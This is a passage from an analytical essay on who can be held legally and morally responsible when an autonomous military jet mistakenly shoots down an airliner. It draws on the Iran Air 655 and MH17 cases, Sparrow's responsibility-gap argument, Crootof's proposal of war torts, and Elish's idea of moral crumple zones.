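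Prosecutors could also try command responsibility, under which superiors answer for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinate who committed the crime, and must have known, or had reason to know, about it. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that the doctrine would never apply to an autonomous weapon, because a machine has no mental state and so cannot commit the underlying crime. This seems right under current law. A commander who knew about a dangerous fault would instead have to answer for their own recklessness.

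The law of war also requires precautions. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The commander could have ordered the jet to get a camera image before firing, or arranged for civil controllers to report any airliner that lost contact nearby. If those steps were feasible, failing to take them probably broke the rule. A careless breach would help a claim against the state, but it would not automatically make the commander a war criminal.

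A programmer is even harder to convict. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) says that causing an attack is not enough to make someone legally responsible for it, because responsibility still requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Teams write large programs that no single member fully understands, so it would be difficult to prove what any one programmer knew.

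Crootof opposes making negligence a war crime, because mistakes are so common in war that nearly every commander could become a criminal. National law can go further. In 1979 an American military appeals court suggested that the armed forces have a special need to punish negligent killing. Crootof's concern is less convincing for engineers, who work far from the fighting and have time to check their work.

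Before a new weapon enters service, the 1977 protocol requires states to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers would need to ask how the software performs against airliners with broken transponders, and ask again after significant updates. This duty falls on the state, and the protocol sets no penalty for a careless reviewer. States also seldom publish their reviews. (The senior review in Directive 3000.09 is a separate American policy.)

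Families could sue the manufacturer under product liability law, usually by proving that a defect in the jet caused the deaths. A post on the legal site Rethinking SLIC points out that these claims do not require proof of criminal intent. But American law gives arms makers strong protection. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court went further and threw out a lawsuit that relatives of people killed aboard Iran Air flight 655 had brought against the government and companies that helped build the combat system of the warship that shot down the plane.

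### What the state would owe

International law requires a state to make full reparation for wrongful acts attributable to it. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon's actions should count as those of the state that deploys it. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) likewise finds that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility.

Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, asks which state is accountable, for what and to whom. This could be hard to answer in a coalition, where one country's fighter might identify the target, the crew of another's radar aircraft might approve the attack, and a third's uncrewed jet might fire.

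Someone would also have to show that the attack broke a rule. If the commander took every feasible precaution, an honest mistake might not violate the law of war. In a later article also titled *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) calls this a "built-in accountability gap", because nobody is liable for lawful, unintended harm.

The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, could fill part of that gap. After the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, governments agreed to amend it to require states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment, which took effect in 1998, makes no explicit exception for mistaken identity, so the victims' government could argue that it doesn't matter what the attacker believed the aircraft was. The attacking state would reply that the convention preserves the freedom of action of countries at war, so the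 rule is more useful when the mistake happens in peacetime.

A state can be held responsible for a shoot-down even if nobody identifies the person who fired, as happened with Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. A missile destroyed the airliner above eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. In May 2025 the council of the UN's civil aviation agency found that Russia had breached its obligations, and in July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. Russia denies involvement.

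In 2022 a Dutch court tried three men in their absence and convicted them of murdering the people aboard MH17. The judges held that believing the target was a military aircraft would be no defence, because the men had no right to take part in the fighting. A soldier in a regular army who made the same mistake would have much better legal protection.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz and had followed them into Iranian waters. Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, including 66 children.

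The crew thought an Iranian F-14 fighter was attacking them. The ship's own data later contradicted much of what they had reported:

| | What the crew believed | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Sending a military code linked to F-14s | Sending a civil code |
| Height | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily |
| Timetable | No matching airline flight | A scheduled flight, running about half an hour late |

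At least one officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this. The captain of a nearby American frigate had been watching the same aircraft and had decided it was not a threat.

Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner as an F-14, but the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data under stress. Investigators thought an operator had probably left an electronic query pointed at the airport after the airliner moved away, and so picked up a reply from a military aircraft there. The inquiry's version is more convincing because it rests on the ship's recordings, though the Navy had an interest in defending an expensive new system.

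The inquiry concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a recommendation to censure the officer who coordinated the ship's air defences. The Navy publicly punished no one. In 1990 it gave Rogers the Legion of Merit, a high award, for his service as the ship's captain.

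The United States offered to compensate the families within days. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the two governments reached a settlement that included $61.8 million for the victims' families, at $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. The United States never admitted legal fault.

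A human decision to fire therefore led to almost no personal accountability. American courts also convicted nobody over the 1994 Black Hawk shoot-down. But in 2023 an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces over the destruction of a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran three years earlier. Supporters of human control can also reply that the Navy could have punished identifiable people and chose not to. With an autonomous jet, it might have nobody it could fairly punish.

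### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody whom anyone could fairly blame. The argument by Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, has five steps:

1. A war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Accidents happen, but an army should not use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.
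2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned users that the machine might attack the wrong target, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict or control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets, because orders then influence its actions without determining them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
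5. Nobody is therefore responsible for what the machine does, and using it in war is unethical.

Unlike the jet that hit the airliner by mistake, the aircraft in Sparrow's example knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. When a weapon is merely unpredictable, Sparrow accepts a comparison with artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The jet that hit the airliner is closer to a stray shell, because it misidentified the target while carrying out its orders. By Sparrow's reasoning, its commander could probably be held responsible.

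He also compares future weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but are too young to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) with the example of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa. Nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the people those children killed. Someone who gives a weapon to a person or machine not competent to use it is responsible for the result, much like someone who lets a learner drive alone.

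Simpson and Müller accept a smaller gap in responsibility. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, there may be nobody to blame. They think an autonomous weapon could also have a "tolerance level", a required degree of reliability in attacking only lawful targets. If everyone did their job, some of the deaths that still occurred would be nobody's fault. They would allow this only if the weapon put civilians at less risk than human forces do and the risk was as low as technology permits.

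A critic could object that the air force protects its own pilots by shifting the danger to foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing this to building a dam above a village. The villagers face a new risk that the dam will burst, but they are still better off if the floods it prevents were more dangerous. This answer works only if the total risk falls. If uncrewed jets make half as many mistakes per patrol but fly four times as many patrols, civilians are in twice as much danger.

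Showing that the condition is met would also take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a jet wrongly attacks fewer than one in 10,000 airliners it encounters, testers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a mistake. Simulations could supply that many, but only realistic ones would provide much evidence.

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) challenges Sparrow's claim that the commander lacks control. In Himmelreich's account, a person controls an outcome if it would reliably happen when they gave an order and reliably not happen when they did not. The commander in the example did not control whether the jet hit this particular airliner. But sending the jet created a risk that it would hit an airliner, and keeping it on the ground would have avoided that risk. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough to partly ground responsibility.

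This is persuasive if the commander had a real choice about whether to send the jet. But Himmelreich deals only with control and sets aside what the commander needs to know to be responsible. Responsibility may also mean having to explain the decision and apologise, which is much less than being guilty of 180 deaths.

Other replies rely on military rank. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* spreads responsibility through the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* suggests that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. A general whose career depended on the jet's behaviour would have good reason to study the test results, and it would be fair to hold a volunteer to the promise. But the promise would mean little without a specific penalty.

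The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that the responsibility gap exists but thinks it need not be a problem. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* replies that it makes no sense to speak of a gap that troubles nobody. After a mistaken shoot-down, at least the victims' families would want someone to answer for it.

### Paying without proving fault

Crootof thinks states should compensate victims even if no one proves that a person was at fault. She proposes a category of "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state owes reparation. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone.) An attack could be a war tort, a war crime or both.

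She favours strict liability for autonomous weapons, the rule many countries apply to people who keep dangerous animals. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the families would get nothing if the air force had been careful, and they would find it hard to prove that it had been careless. Under strict liability, the state would pay either way, unless it could prove that the victims had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. The government would then have a reason to fly fewer dangerous patrols and to make each one safer.

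That incentive may be weak. At the higher rate from 1996, the families of 180 people would receive $54 million. If one patrol in 5,000 led to such a disaster, the expected cost would be $10,800 per patrol, which is very little next to the price of a jet. The payments would have to be far larger to change how often the air force flies.

Collecting them would be difficult too. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and in 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance. China, France, Russia and the United States had not. Crootof suggests a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims whose own governments would not, but states would have to agree to the tribunal as well.

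She is hopeful because states already make voluntary payments. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq, or their families, between 2001 and early 2007. She also suspects that the United States refused to admit fault over Iran Air 655 largely because Iran called the attack a crime and a massacre. A separate word for wrongs without guilt might make such admissions easier. But a government that pays voluntarily can choose the amount, and it may not want to give that up.

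### When the supervisor takes the blame

A government under pressure to punish someone might choose the supervisor. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduces the phrase in its title for cases in which people blame someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to a summary from EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

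Crootof cites Elish's work on Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard. The aircraft had stalled so severely that its stall alarm went silent. Whenever the pilot did the right thing, the alarm came back on, suggesting he was making a mistake. The alarm had misled the pilot, but an investigator who looked only at the controls could still blame him for the crash.

A milder version of this problem occurred in 1988. The Vincennes's large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller screens and compare successive numbers to tell whether the airliner was climbing. Aegis may have worked as designed, but its design made the climb easy to miss.

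The supervisor in the airliner case had fifteen seconds, four jets to watch and a screen that showed 96% certainty. Putting a human on the loop gives the public someone to blame, but it is unfair to blame that person for failing at a job nobody could have done. Investigators should ask whether a well-trained supervisor with the same screen and workload would have noticed the mistake. They could test this by showing other supervisors a recording of the encounter, mixed in with recordings of real bombers. If nine out of ten let the shot go ahead, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job.

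*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* warns that commanders may use autonomous systems as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgement. A commander who chose the threshold, the patrol area and the number of jets per supervisor should not be able to blame the software for a wrongful shoot-down.

### What the jet could record

An uncrewed fighter could keep much better evidence than a pilot's memory. The Vincennes showed how valuable such evidence can be, because without its recordings, investigators might have had to rely on a crew who remembered a diving fighter. A crewed jet can record its radar and radio too, but not what the pilot was thinking. Besides its sensor data and the options it rejected, an uncrewed jet could store:

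- The software's changing estimate of what the aircraft was.
- The score it gave each option.
- The software version, the thresholds in force, and who had set them and when.
- What the supervisor's screen displayed, and any reply.

Investigators could also rerun the same program with one input changed. If it still fired when they added a civil transponder reply, the missing reply was not the cause. They would need the original type of computer, because tiny differences between processors can alter what a program does.

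These records might show an investigator that the software's estimate jumped from 60% to 96% in two seconds, but not why. Crootof notes that even the designers of a neural network may be unable to tell why it acted as it did. The records could also be lost if the jet crashes or is shot down, so the jet should transmit the most important data before it fires, when the link allows.

The records would have to go to people outside the unit that sent the jet. Military investigators would need all of them, including test reports and the legal advice behind the order. Judges could examine secret material in closed session. The victims' government would need enough of the original data to check the official account, and the families would need at least a clear explanation. An air force would resist sharing details that could help an enemy fool its sensors, and some of that resistance would be reasonable.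 It could still give an independent body a sealed copy of the data right after each engagement, so nobody could alter the evidence while governments argued over who may see it.
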